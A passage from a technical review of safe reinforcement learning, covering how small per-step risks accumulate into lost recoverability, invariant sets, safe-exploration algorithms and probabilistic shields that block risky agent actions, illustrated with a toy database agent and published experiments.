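The late recalls are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Even an agent that took no risk in its first 3,000 steps and then deliberately destroyed its way back to the safe state would score about 0.95.

The average is the right number for some operators. An operator who runs a thousand such agents and recalls them at random, after a mean of 1,000 steps, should expect about 908 to stop safely. But the average is misleading for a single long run, and it depends on a guess about when recalls happen. If the mean were 10,000 steps, the average for the same agent would be 0.50.

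The average also assumes that the recall does not depend on what the agent is doing, so it does not cover a supervisor who halts the agent because they see a half-finished change.

A guarantee that holds at every time has to cover the worst possible recall time. The bound p × q from the first section is a guarantee of this kind. An operator who wants a 0.9 chance of a successful abort at every step must end the careful work after 1,043 steps. Such a guarantee is more restrictive than the averaged condition because it needs a stated horizon and rules out the endless policy that the averaged condition accepts. Fixing the recall at step N in the averaged condition does not give the same protection, since an agent could take large risks midway and return to safety by step N.

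### Learning where the way back lies

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) obtains a guarantee that holds at every time by assuming instead that the agent knows exactly where each move leads but not which states are dangerous. In its algorithm, SafeMDP, the agent takes noisy measurements of a safety feature, such as the steepness of the ground. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited points from nearby measurements and gives an error range for each prediction, supplies a lower bound on safety elsewhere. The agent also knows a limit on how fast safety can change with distance.

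SafeMDP starts from a small set of states that people know to be safe, and it admits a new state only if the state passes three tests:

- the lower bound puts it above the safety threshold;
- the agent can reach it in one move from the states already admitted;
- the agent can get back from it to those states, passing only through states above the threshold.

The agent then travels to the most uncertain admitted state that might enlarge the set, takes a measurement there and repeats. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with at least a chosen probability, every state on the path is safe and the agent eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a specified accuracy.

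This probability is a confidence in what the agent has learned, and unlike the careful agent's, it doesn't fall as the run gets longer. The moves have no randomness, so the agent can lose its way back only if some error range is wrong. If all the ranges are right, the return probability is 1 at every step.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of the same part of Mars, beside a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that checked the slopes but not the way back soon reached a state with no safe path onwards. One that checked the way back but not the slopes crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. However, the experiment used narrower error ranges than the theorem requires, because the required ones made the rover very cautious. Turchetta and colleagues say that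 the narrower ranges aim at safety in each iteration rather than over all iterations together, and that the 2012 experiments made the same choice. The run therefore shows that the three tests work together, but only the proof supports the guarantee for the whole path.

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace it with a weighted average of nearby measurements, whose update time doesn't grow with the amount of data. They prove the same kind of whole-path guarantee. In their tests, the method found nearly three times as many safe states as the Gaussian-process baseline, with no violations. The method still assumes that each move has a known, certain result.

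### When the moves themselves are random

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, let the transitions be random and unknown. Their agent learns about dangerous actions by trying similar ones where it is safe to do so. They require a guarantee for the whole run, not a separate one for each step. An action counts as safe only if some policy returns from it to the initial safe set with probability one, without taking any dangerous action on the way.

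To certify this, the agent must know every outcome an action can have, so it needs a known minimum probability for any possible outcome. With a minimum of 0.0001, an agent would need about 30,000 trials of the careful step to be 95% sure of having seen an outcome that rare, and each trial might end in Stuck. If it did discover the risk, it would have to reject the careful step, because it cannot return from Stuck. In two small simulated worlds, the safe algorithms reached no unsafe states, while three ordinary ones reached between 83 and 5,016 on average.

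Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, study the intermediate case, in which the agent knows the probabilities of its moves but not which states are dangerous. For a finite set of states, they too require return with probability one. Their algorithm keeps a state only if some action has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the safe set and no chance of leaving the permitted states. It removes the states that fail this check and repeats the check until none fail. If a random move takes the agent the wrong way, it can then always try again, and because the set is finite it will eventually succeed. In their version for continuous states, where the noise is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, they drop the return requirement and check only immediate safety and arrival.

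These methods thus go back to requiring certain return, which Moldovan and Abbeel thought too restrictive, and apply the probability to the agent's beliefs instead. This suits a rover whose main danger is an unmapped slope, but the 2012 condition, or a bound such as p × q, is still the right form for a database whose stop command fails one time in a thousand.

Learned recovery policies can also be unreliable. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a training method in which a recovery policy can take over from the learner, tested that policy from states that a trained robot had reached. The policy succeeded 97 to 100% of the time on two simulated robots, but only 70 to 91% on a third, called Ant. Earlier recovery-based methods failed on Ant, with 38,000 to 55,000 falls, because the robot kept returning to states from which recovery often failed.

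The agent can also ask for help before doing anything that might be irreversible. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the agent a mentor and let it transfer knowledge between similar situations. They prove that its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the run, so the agent asks for help less and less often even though some mistakes are permanent.

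## How small risks add up, and when a promise can last for ever

The careful database agent has only a one in ten thousand chance of going wrong at each step, but in almost a tenth of its 1,000-step runs it becomes unable to return to a safe state. Because risks add up this way, a promise of recoverability can hold over a stated horizon if the risks are small enough, but over an unlimited run it can hold only if the agent eventually stops taking risks, or takes them so rarely that their sum stays finite.

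### A constant risk at every step

Let ε be the *per-step risk*, the chance that one step loses the way back for good, and suppose it is the same at every step whatever happened before. The agent gets through the first step with probability 1 − ε. Of the runs that do, a share 1 − ε also get through the next step, which leaves (1 − ε)² of all runs. After N steps,

P(no loss in N steps) = (1 − ε)^N.

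| Steps | ε = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.9990 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.9990 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 100,000 | about 0 | 0.00005 | 0.368 | 0.905 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.00005 | 0.368 |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because, for small ε, (1 − ε)^N is very close to e^(−Nε), which depends only on the product Nε. An agent with a tenth of the risk per step can therefore run ten times as long with the same chance of success. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run lasts 10,000 steps on average, but 63% of runs end sooner and half end within about 6,900 steps.

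Engineers usually start from the *risk budget*, the total chance of failure B that they will allow over a whole run. Solving the formula for ε gives

ε = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/N).

To keep the total risk over 10,000 steps to 1%, each step can carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000,000. A 10% limit allows about 1 in 95,000 per step. Even a careful step, with a risk of 1 in 10,000, reaches the 1% limit if repeated 100 times.

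If the risks differ between steps, the chance of avoiding Stuck is still the product of the factors 1 − ε, and a few dangerous steps can add as much risk as all the others combined. Suppose the database agent's 1,000 steps include five changes, each started and then pushed through at a 2% risk. The chance of avoiding Stuck is then 0.9999^990 × 0.98^5, or about 0.819. The five pushes nearly double the risk of the run, from 9.5% to 18.1%, because each adds about as much risk as 202 careful steps.

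### When failures coincide and when they don't

The product formula holds even if the failures are related, as long as each factor uses the *hazard*, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard is at most ε after every possible history, the chance of surviving N steps is at least (1 − ε)^N.

Often, though, an engineer knows only the probability of a fault at a given step, averaged over all circumstances. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one fault over many steps depends on how faults at different steps are related.

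| Relation between the faults | Chance of any fault in 1,000 steps | In 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| They all coincide | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| They are independent | 9.5% | 63% |
| They never coincide | 10% | 100% |

Faults all coincide if, for example, one server in 10,000 has a defect that makes every step fail. An agent on that server fails at the first step, and agents on other servers never fail. Faults never coincide if the agent is stranded when its access token expires, and the token is equally likely to expire at any one of the next 10,000 steps. The hazard then rises during the run, from 1 in 10,000 at the first step to 1 in 9,001 at step 1,000 and certainty at step 10,000.

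The chance of at least one fault is at most the sum of the chances of the individual faults. This is the *union bound*, and it holds however the faults are related. The average number of faults per run is Nε. Every run with a fault contributes at least one, so the share of runs with a fault can't exceed Nε. The share reaches Nε when no run has more than one fault, which makes that case worse than independence.

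When the total risk is small, the union bound is only slightly more pessimistic than assuming independent faults. If the individual risks sum to 1%, independent faults would give a 0.995% chance of at least one fault. The bound becomes useless as the sum approaches 100%, just as the barrier-certificate bound B(s_0) + cN did for long runs.

When faults coincide, the typical run is safer, but an operator can lose many agents at once. With independent faults, an operator with 1,000 agents running 1,000 steps each should expect to lose about 95 of them. If one shared defect strikes all the agents together, the operator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all of them and otherwise loses none.

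The average also doesn't show how risk differs between deployments. Suppose half of all deployments carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 1 in 5,000 per step, so that the average is again 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 steps, 0.909 of the runs survive, compared with 0.905 if every deployment carried the average risk. After 100,000 steps, half survive, compared with 0.00005, because the risk-free half can run for ever.

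### What it means to stay in a set for ever

A set of states is *almost-surely invariant* if a run that starts anywhere in it stays there for ever with probability one. A robust invariant set must also withstand probability-zero disturbances that the model allows.

Bounded-probability invariance is a weaker requirement. In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) define a set as invariant over N steps at level p if, from every state in it, some policy keeps the run inside for all N steps with probability at least p. Their infinite-horizon version requires the same for an unlimited run. They contrast both definitions with earlier ones that only require the state to be inside the set with probability at least p at each time. A machine that leaves its set at random for one step in every hundred meets the earlier requirement at level 0.99, but if its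 departures are independent, its chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps is about 0.00004.

To find the largest invariant set at level p in a finite model, Gao and colleagues start with all the permitted states and compute the best chance of staying in that set from each one. They delete the states whose chance is below p. A smaller set is harder to stay in, so they recompute the chances for the remaining states and repeat both steps until none is below p.

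In the database example, the permitted states Clean, Half-done and Safe stop are together invariant for ever at level 0.98. At level 0.99 the procedure deletes Half-done, because its best chance is 0.98901, and keeps Clean and Safe stop. Both results depend on a policy that goes to Safe stop as soon as it can, so they do not apply to an agent that keeps working.

### Why a risk that never fades makes failure certain

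Suppose the hazard is at least some fixed ε above zero at every step, whatever has happened before.

- The chance of surviving N steps is then at most (1 − ε)^N.
- A run that survives for ever also survives its first N steps, so its chance of surviving for ever is at most (1 − ε)^N too.
- This holds for every N, and (1 − ε)^N falls below any positive number if N is large enough.
- The chance of surviving for ever is therefore smaller than every positive number, so it is zero.

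We cannot tell from the argument when the failure will come. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of survival drops below one in a million after about 138,000 steps. With a risk of one in a trillion per step, the agent would complete a million steps with probability 0.999999, although its chance of surviving for ever would still be zero.

The hazard doesn't have to be positive at every step. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, proved a version for blocks of m steps. If the chance of staying in the set for m steps is at most ρ < 1 from every state, then the chance of staying for n steps is at most ρ^k, where k is the number of complete blocks in n. Suppose a system's only risk is a maintenance job once every 1,000 steps, which fails 1% of the time. Its chance of lasting 100,000 steps is at most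 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

In the four-state example, a careful step from Clean carries a risk of 0.0001. Starting a change carries no risk by itself, but the agent must then undo it, push on or stop, and each of these carries a risk of at least 0.01. Any two steps of continued work therefore have at least a 0.0001 chance of ending in Stuck, so an agent that never presses "stop" will certainly end up there eventually, however cleverly it works.

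Barrier certificates lead to the same conclusion. The bound B(s_0) + cN can cover an unlimited run only if c is zero, meaning that B never rises on average. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proved that such a certificate exists whenever the promise is true. From a state s_0, the chance of staying safe for ever is at least p exactly when some nonnegative function B is at least 1 outside the safe set, never rises on average inside it, and is at most 1 − p at s_0. For an agent that always takes careful steps, the condition in Clean is

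B ≥ 0.9999 B + 0.0001,

which forces B to be at least 1, so p can only be zero. For an agent that stops at once, B = 0.001 is enough, and p is 0.999.

### When some state can stay safe for ever

A risk that never fades rules out a promise without a time limit. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, give an exact condition for when such a promise is possible. Their theorem concerns systems whose next state depends on the present state and a random disturbance, and it makes four assumptions:

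- the next state changes continuously with the present state and the disturbance;
- the safe set is closed and bounded, so it has finite extent and includes its edge;
- the disturbances are independent, all follow the same distribution, and lie in a closed and bounded set;
- every disturbance in that set is possible, in the sense that any small neighbourhood of it has positive probability.

Under these assumptions, some state has a positive chance of staying in the safe set for ever if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set.

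One direction is immediate because a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other direction, let V(s) be the chance of staying safe for ever from state s, and let m be the largest value of V in the safe set. Let S be the set of safe states where V(s) = m, which the assumptions ensure is not empty.

The value V(s) is the average of V over the possible next states, where states outside the safe set count as 0. For a state in S, this average equals the maximum m. An average can equal the maximum only if values below the maximum have probability zero, so the next state is also in S with probability one. Repeating this argument shows that the run stays in S for ever with probability one, so m = 1.

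Now suppose some allowed disturbance could push the system out of S. By continuity, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same. Together they have positive probability, which contradicts the previous step. So no allowed disturbance can push the system out, and S is a robust invariant set.

The proof also shows that the highest chance of staying safe for ever, over all starting states, is either 0% or 100%. If the chance from one state is 30%, the chance from some other state is 100%, and the 30% is the chance of reaching such a state before something goes wrong.

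Tkachev and Abate had already proved that, in a closed and bounded set, the chance of staying for ever is zero from every state exactly when the set has no *absorbing* subset, meaning one that the process leaves with probability zero. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) gives the same result for processes with actions, where the set must contain an "attractor" for the chance to be positive. Wu and colleagues credit Tkachev and Abate with the equivalence for almost-sure invariance and add the step to robust invariance, which lets an engineer search for the set knowing only which disturbances are possible.

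### The same result for finite models

In a finite Markov decision process, an action's possible outcomes act as the disturbances. Some policy has a positive chance of staying in a permitted set for ever if and only if that set contains a non-empty subset S in which every state has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in S. Gao and colleagues call S a robust controlled invariant set.

One can find the largest such subset by repeated deletion, as in the algorithm of Shinde and colleagues but without the requirement to get closer to a safe set. A state goes if each of its actions has some possible outcome outside the remaining set. In the database example:

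1. In the first round, Half-done goes, because all three of its actions can lead to Stuck. Clean remains, because starting a change always leads to Half-done, which was still in the set.
2. In the second round, Clean goes, because starting a change now leads outside the set and its other actions can lead to Stuck.
3. Safe stop remains, since the run never leaves it.

If the deletion had removed every state, permanent safety would have been impossible. Every action in a deleted state has a positive chance of leading out of the permitted set or to a state deleted in an earlier round. A series of such moves leaves the permitted set in at most as many steps as it has states. Because a finite model has a smallest positive transition probability, the chance of leaving within that many steps is always at least some fixed positive number. By the block argument of Tkachev and Abate, the system then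 eventually leaves with probability 1.

The procedure uses only whether a probability is zero, not its size. Reducing the risk of a careful step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion would therefore not change the answer, but reducing it to exactly zero would, because the agent could then take careful steps for ever. If undoing a change never failed, Clean and Half-done would form an invariant set, although the agent would have to keep starting changes and undoing them. If pushing on never failed, the agent could complete one change after another without risk.

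A very small change to a model can break a promise to stay in a safe set for ever. Tkachev and Abate start with a model in which the chance of staying for ever is 1 from some states, then add a probability δ at each step of a random jump that may lead outside the set. The best chance of staying for ever falls from 1 to 0, however small δ > 0 is. But over N steps, the chance of staying falls by at most Nδ, by the union bound. If δ is one in a billion, it falls by at most 0.1 percentage points over a million steps.

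Even Safe stop is invariant only because the table has no way out of it. If someone can restart the database agent by mistake, the true model does have a way out. A promise that lasts for ever always depends on a claim that some event is impossible, and no finite number of observations can distinguish an impossible event from a sufficiently rare one.

### Settling into an invariant set

When an invariant set exists, the agent needs to take risks only until it gets there. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that the chance of staying safe for ever is then the chance of safely reaching such a set. The database agent has a 0.904 chance of stopping safely after 1,000 careful steps, and no later step lowers that chance, so it is also the agent's chance of staying safe for ever.

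Wu and colleagues use this to get unlimited guarantees from risky starting points. In one of their examples, the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and each step multiplies the system's position by

0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d,

where r is the distance from the centre and d is a random number between −1 and 1. The worst disturbance, d = 1, multiplies the position by 0.9 + r². This doesn't push the system outwards as long as r² is at most 0.1, so the robust invariant set is a small disc that covers a tenth of the safe area.

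Outside the small disc, a series of extreme disturbances could drive the system out of the safe set, but d is typically only about 0.07, so the position roughly halves at each step. With a guaranteed success rate of 0.97 per step, the method guarantees probabilities of 0.97, 0.86 and 0.63 for states that reach the disc within one, five and fifteen steps. These figures hold for an unlimited run, with 99.9% confidence because the method estimates the disturbances from samples. The certified region covers 87% of the safe area. An earlier method that multiplied by 0.97 at every step of the horizon guaranteed less than 0.05 after 100 steps, although the system is no more dangerous than before.

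The requirement for a robust invariant set thus affects where the system must end up, and the probabilities affect how likely it is to get there. Restricting the system to the small disc would give up nine tenths of the safe area to guard against disturbances that almost never occur.

### Spending ever smaller risks

An agent can also survive for ever without reaching a risk-free state if its risks shrink fast enough. Let ε_t be the hazard at step t, always below 1. The chance of surviving for ever is positive exactly when the sum of the ε_t is finite.

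If the sum of the per-step risks is finite, the risks after some step add up to less than 1. The agent has a positive chance of reaching that step and, by the union bound, a positive chance of never failing once it gets there. If the sum is infinite, the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) implies that the chance of surviving N steps is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first N risks. This bound tends to zero as N grows.

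An agent that takes a 0.5% risk at its first step and halves the risk at each later step has a total risk of at most 1%, so it survives for ever with probability at least 0.99. If the risk at step t is instead 1% divided by t, it still shrinks towards zero, but the sum of the risks grows without limit and the agent is certain to fail eventually. The sum grows so slowly that the agent has a 0.87 chance of surviving a million steps.

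The theorem of Wu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because its assumptions exclude such a system unless it contains a risk-free state. If the state includes the number of steps taken, the safe set is unbounded. Relabelling step t as the point 1/t makes the set bounded, but the point 0 must be added to make it closed. The risk at 0 is zero by continuity, so 0 is itself an invariant set, which the run approaches but never reaches.

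In a finite model, an action's probabilities don't shrink with time, so the agent can reduce its hazard only by taking risky actions less and less often, and it needs somewhere safe to wait in between. With the risk-free "wait" action imagined earlier, Clean and Safe stop would form an invariant set, and the database agent could spread its careful steps over an unlimited run. The total risk would still depend on the number of careful steps, so a 1% risk limit would allow 100 of them, whether the agent took them in an hour or over a century.

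## Shields that block actions to keep a run within its risk limit

A risk limit of 1% allows the database agent about 100 careful steps, but nothing in the model stops it from taking more. A *shield* checks each proposed action and replaces any whose estimated risk is too high. It needs a model of the environment but not a model of how the agent chooses its actions, so the same shield can protect a trained agent or one that is still learning.

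Before the run, engineers decide which states count as bad. A backward recursion then gives each state a *least risk*, the smallest chance of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from there, or a sound upper bound on that chance. During the run, every step has three parts:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The shield works out the action's risk, which is the chance of reaching a bad state if the agent takes this action and then acts as safely as possible. This is the average of the least risks of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
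3. If the risk passes the shield's test, the agent takes the action. If not, it takes the safest action instead.

The oldest test allows an action only if its risk equals the least risk of the current state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls this the classical shield. It works well when the agent can avoid bad states with certainty, because the shielded agent then never reaches one, and the shield never interferes with an agent that would have avoided them anyway. But the database agent can't avoid all risk, so in Clean the classical shield allows only "stop".

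### Aiming a shield at recoverability

To protect the agent's way back to safety, a shield can treat every state outside the recoverable set R_q as bad. If it keeps the probability of reaching a bad state at or below a limit ν, the run stays in R_q with probability p ≥ 1 − ν. An abort at any moment then succeeds with probability at least p × q, and so at least (1 − ν) × q. With ν = 1% and q = 0.98, that is about 0.970.

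The examples below use q = 0.98 and allow two steps for the abort, so Stuck is the only bad state. With q = 0.99, the shield would have to forbid every change.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield on a similar idea. It trains a backup policy alongside the task policy, and the shield allows an action only if the backup policy could take over afterwards at an acceptable risk. The backup policy is meant to avoid harm forever, whereas an abort must also reach a safe state. These goals differ if the agent can wait without risk, because an agent that always waits does no harm but never reaches a state where people can leave it.

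### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their *δ-shield* allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 every action does. At δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the shield never leaves the agent without a move, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

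In the database example, the test gives these results:

| State | Action | Risk of the action | Largest δ that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | stop | 0.001 | 1 |
| Clean | careful step | 0.0011 | 0.909 |
| Clean | start change | 0.01099 | 0.091 |
| Half-done | undo | 0.01099 | 1 |
| Half-done | push on | 0.02098 | 0.52 |
| Half-done | stop | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which a player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They learned a probability model of the ghosts' movements from small mazes. The safety model can leave out the dots because they don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. In one maze, this reduced the model from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. They calculated the danger only ten steps ahead and for each ghost separately. Even so, computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours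 on one processor core.

An agent then trained for 300 games, with and without the shield. It scored 10 points for each dot, lost a point at each step, and gained or lost 500 points at the end.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
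| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but the agent never won in the largest one. According to Jansen and colleagues, a shield that looks ten steps ahead can't stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player before it finishes the game.

In the other test, a fork-lift robot had to deliver packages in a warehouse without colliding with other units. Without a shield, it completed 16% of its episodes, with an average score of −186. A shield that acted at the two crossings nearest the exit raised the completion rate to 31%, and one that covered the eight nearest crossings raised it to 71%, with an average score of 420. Both tests show that a shield can help a learner by preventing its worst mistakes, but they don't test whether the shield keeps a run within a risk limit, because δ doesn't set one.

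### Why a limit on each action does not limit the run

With δ = 0.9, the shield allows every careful step. Each successful step returns the agent to Clean with the same least risk as before, so the shield treats all careful steps the same. After 10,000 of them, the agent has about a 63% chance of being in Stuck. Raising δ above 0.909 blocks careful steps altogether. No value of δ stops the agent after, say, a hundred careful steps.

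Jansen and colleagues warned that a sequence of bad choices could still break the safety requirement with high probability. They suggested a stricter test that calculates each action's risk under the worst possible later choices and blocks the action if that risk is above a threshold. They noted that this may block too many actions, or leave the agent with no permitted action. In the example, the worst choices after a careful step lead to Stuck with certainty, so the test would block the careful step.

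A fixed threshold for the risk of each action has the same weakness as δ. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a threshold to sort states into four types, and they build small decision trees that show an operator why the shield blocked an action. With a threshold of 1% and a long horizon, the database states fall into these types:

- Safe stop is *safe*, because no action there is too risky.
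- Clean is *critical*, because a careful step passes but starting a change does not.
- Half-done is *dangerous*, because every action exceeds the threshold, and the shield allows only the safest one, "undo".
- Stuck is *unsafe*, because the harm has already happened.

The careful step has a risk of 0.11% and passes every time, so this shield also lets the agent drift into Stuck.

A δ-shield can let even a short run exceed its risk limit. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages and a limit of 10%. At each of the first two stages, the agent can choose a safe action or a gamble that ends badly 10% of the time. The third stage has an unavoidable 10% risk, so an agent that never gambles just meets the limit. At either of the first two stages, gambling and then acting safely has a 19% risk. This is less than twice the 10% risk of the safe action, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows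 both gambles. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can block the wrong action. Over ten steps, the plan from Clean with the lowest risk is to take nine careful steps and then start a change, because the danger of being in Half-done comes after the tenth step. This plan has a risk of 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for stopping at once. A δ-shield with δ = 0.95 and a ten-step horizon would therefore block "stop" and allow careful steps. A supervisor's abort command must bypass such a shield.

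### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would keep every agent within the risk limit and leave alone every agent that would have met the limit without help. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero and some policy can meet it. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can do both.

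Suppose the risk limit is 50%. A random first move takes the agent to room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has one safe door and one that always leads to a bad state. An agent that uses the dangerous door in only one room has a 50% risk and meets the limit. A reckless agent that uses it in both has a 100% risk. Now suppose the reckless agent is in room A and proposes the dangerous door.

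- If the shield blocks it, the shield also blocks an agent that would have used the safe door in room B. The two agents have behaved identically so far, but the second one met the limit.
- If the shield allows it, the shield must block the dangerous door in room B to keep the reckless agent within the limit. It then also blocks an agent that uses the safe door in room A and the dangerous one in room B, which met the limit too.

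For any other limit, one can add a suitable random step before this model so that the whole run meets the limit exactly when the two-room part has a risk of at most 50%.

More computing power or a better model wouldn't help, because the limit covers every run the agent might have had. The shield has information about only the run that happened, not about what the agent would have done in the other room.

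### Assuming the best or the worst about the agent

A shield must therefore assume something about the choices it can't see. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield*, which assumes that the agent always acts as safely as possible elsewhere. At each step, the shield calculates how much the agent's choice raises the lowest achievable risk and multiplies this increase by the probability of reaching that point. It allows choices as long as the sum of these products doesn't exceed the risk limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start.

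In the three-stage example, suppose the limit is 20%. The least risk is 10%, so the optimistic shield can allow 10 percentage points of extra risk. The first gamble raises the least risk to 19%. This uses 9 of the 10 points, so the shield allows it. The second gamble would also add 9 points, but the agent reaches it only 90% of the time, so it would use 8.1. The total would be 17.1 points, which is over 10, so the shield blocks the second gamble and the run has a risk of 19%.

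The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible wherever the shield can't observe. The worst agent in the example has a risk of 27.1%, which is 7.1 points over the limit, so an agent must avoid that much risk before it may take any. The shield blocks the first gamble because an agent that takes it might also take the second. Declining the first gamble lowers the worst case to 19%, which is within the limit, so the shield then allows the second.

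In the two-room model, the optimistic shield allows the dangerous door in either room, because the agent reaches each room only half the time and using the door there adds 50 percentage points of risk. The reckless agent's risk is then 100%. The pessimistic shield blocks the dangerous door in both rooms, even for agents that would have met the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit but may let the agent exceed it, while the pessimistic shield always enforces the limit but may block policies that meet it.

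### Saturated shields, and how to build them

A *saturated shield* enforces the risk limit and can't allow any more policies without breaking it. In the model with two rooms, one saturated shield allows the dangerous door only in room A, and another allows it only in room B. A third allows the agent to use the door with probability up to one half in each room. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. There are usually many, so someone has to decide which acceptable policies the agent may follow.

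One way to choose which actions a shield permits is to use a log of what an agent has tried to do. The *offline* method of Heck and colleagues starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It goes through the log and provisionally permits each decision after the history that led to it. It then computes the highest risk that any agent could have under the expanded shield, and keeps the decision only if that risk is within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant decision early in the log can use up much of the allowed risk, leaving too little for a more useful one later.

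The *online* method starts with the same cautious shield but needs no log. After each run, it updates the shield using the decisions the agent proposed. The shield therefore blocks a new risky decision the first time but may allow it in later runs.

Updating the shield immediately, instead of between runs, can break the limit. In the model with two rooms, the shield would permit the dangerous door as soon as the reckless agent proposed it in room A, because that decision adds only 50% to the total risk. In a run that led to room B, the shield would permit the dangerous door there for the same reason. The agent's risk would then be 100%, even though the shield's list would be safe at every moment of every run. Updating between runs avoids this because the same list applies to both rooms throughout the next run.

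### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task, in which a system must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In all of these models, some policy avoids bad states with certainty. The δ-shield therefore blocks every risky action, since no positive risk is within a fixed multiple of zero. They also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio.

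In the power-management task, an agent that ignored safety had a 47.9% chance of reaching a bad state. The table gives the risk under each shield and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Limit 1% | Limit 5% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% (77.1%) | 0% (77.1%) | 0% (77.1%) |
| Additive δ-shield | 47.9% (about 100%) | 47.9% (about 100%) | 47.9% (about 100%) |
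| Offline | 1.0% (79.2%) | 5.0% (84.8%) | 9.7% (90.8%) |
| Online | 1.0% (79.0%) | 4.7% (83.9%) | 6.2% (87.0%) |

The additive δ-shield had no visible effect. The online, offline and classical shields met every limit, but the classical shield blocked more of the agent's choices than the other two.

The online shield's figures come from simulated runs of 50 steps, while those for the other three come from an exact calculation, so the two may not be comparable. In the simulations, the optimistic shield allowed almost every choice, yet the risk was only about 16% whatever the limit, probably because many failures happen after step 50. The offline shield is therefore the better comparison with the 47.9%. The proof that the online shield meets the limit doesn't depend on the simulations.

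The results were similar in the corridor, where an agent moving at random reached a bad state 73.3% of the time without a shield. With the online shield, its risk was 4.9%, 9.8% and 19.9% under limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. The optimistic shield left the risk at about 73% under each limit.

The additive δ-shield sometimes did better than the online shield. In the larger drone task with a 20% limit, it allowed a greedy agent 91.5% of its choices at a risk of 13.9%, while the online shield allowed 73.3% at a risk of 19.7%. But when the limit in the same task was 5%, a random agent using the δ-shield had a 10.1% risk. A well-chosen δ can suit a particular agent, but engineers would need to calculate or measure the risk again for each new one.

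The online shield answered between 700 and 1,800 queries per second in these tests and used less than 500 megabytes of memory. It gets slower as runs get longer, because it keeps track of whole histories. In the smaller drone task, its speed fell from about 2,200 queries per second with 10-step runs to about 300 with 200-step runs.

Heck and colleagues also built shields that look only at the current state. These are smaller and learn faster, and in the power-management task with a 20% limit they allowed 92.4% of the greedy agent's choices, against 90.8% for the offline shield. In most other cases they allowed fewer than the offline shield did. For the database agent, a shield without memory can't count careful steps, so to enforce a 1% limit over a run of any length, it would have to require the agent to choose "stop" with a probability of at least 1.1% at every step. The work would then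 end at a random time, after about 90 careful steps on average.

### Carrying the risk allowance in the state

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have a different solution, in which the agent tells the shield how it intends to divide its risk. Each state comes with a number, the *allowance*, which is the most risk the agent may still take from that point. The allowance starts at the limit for the whole run. When the agent proposes an action, it also proposes an allowance for every possible next state, under two rules:

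- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current allowance.
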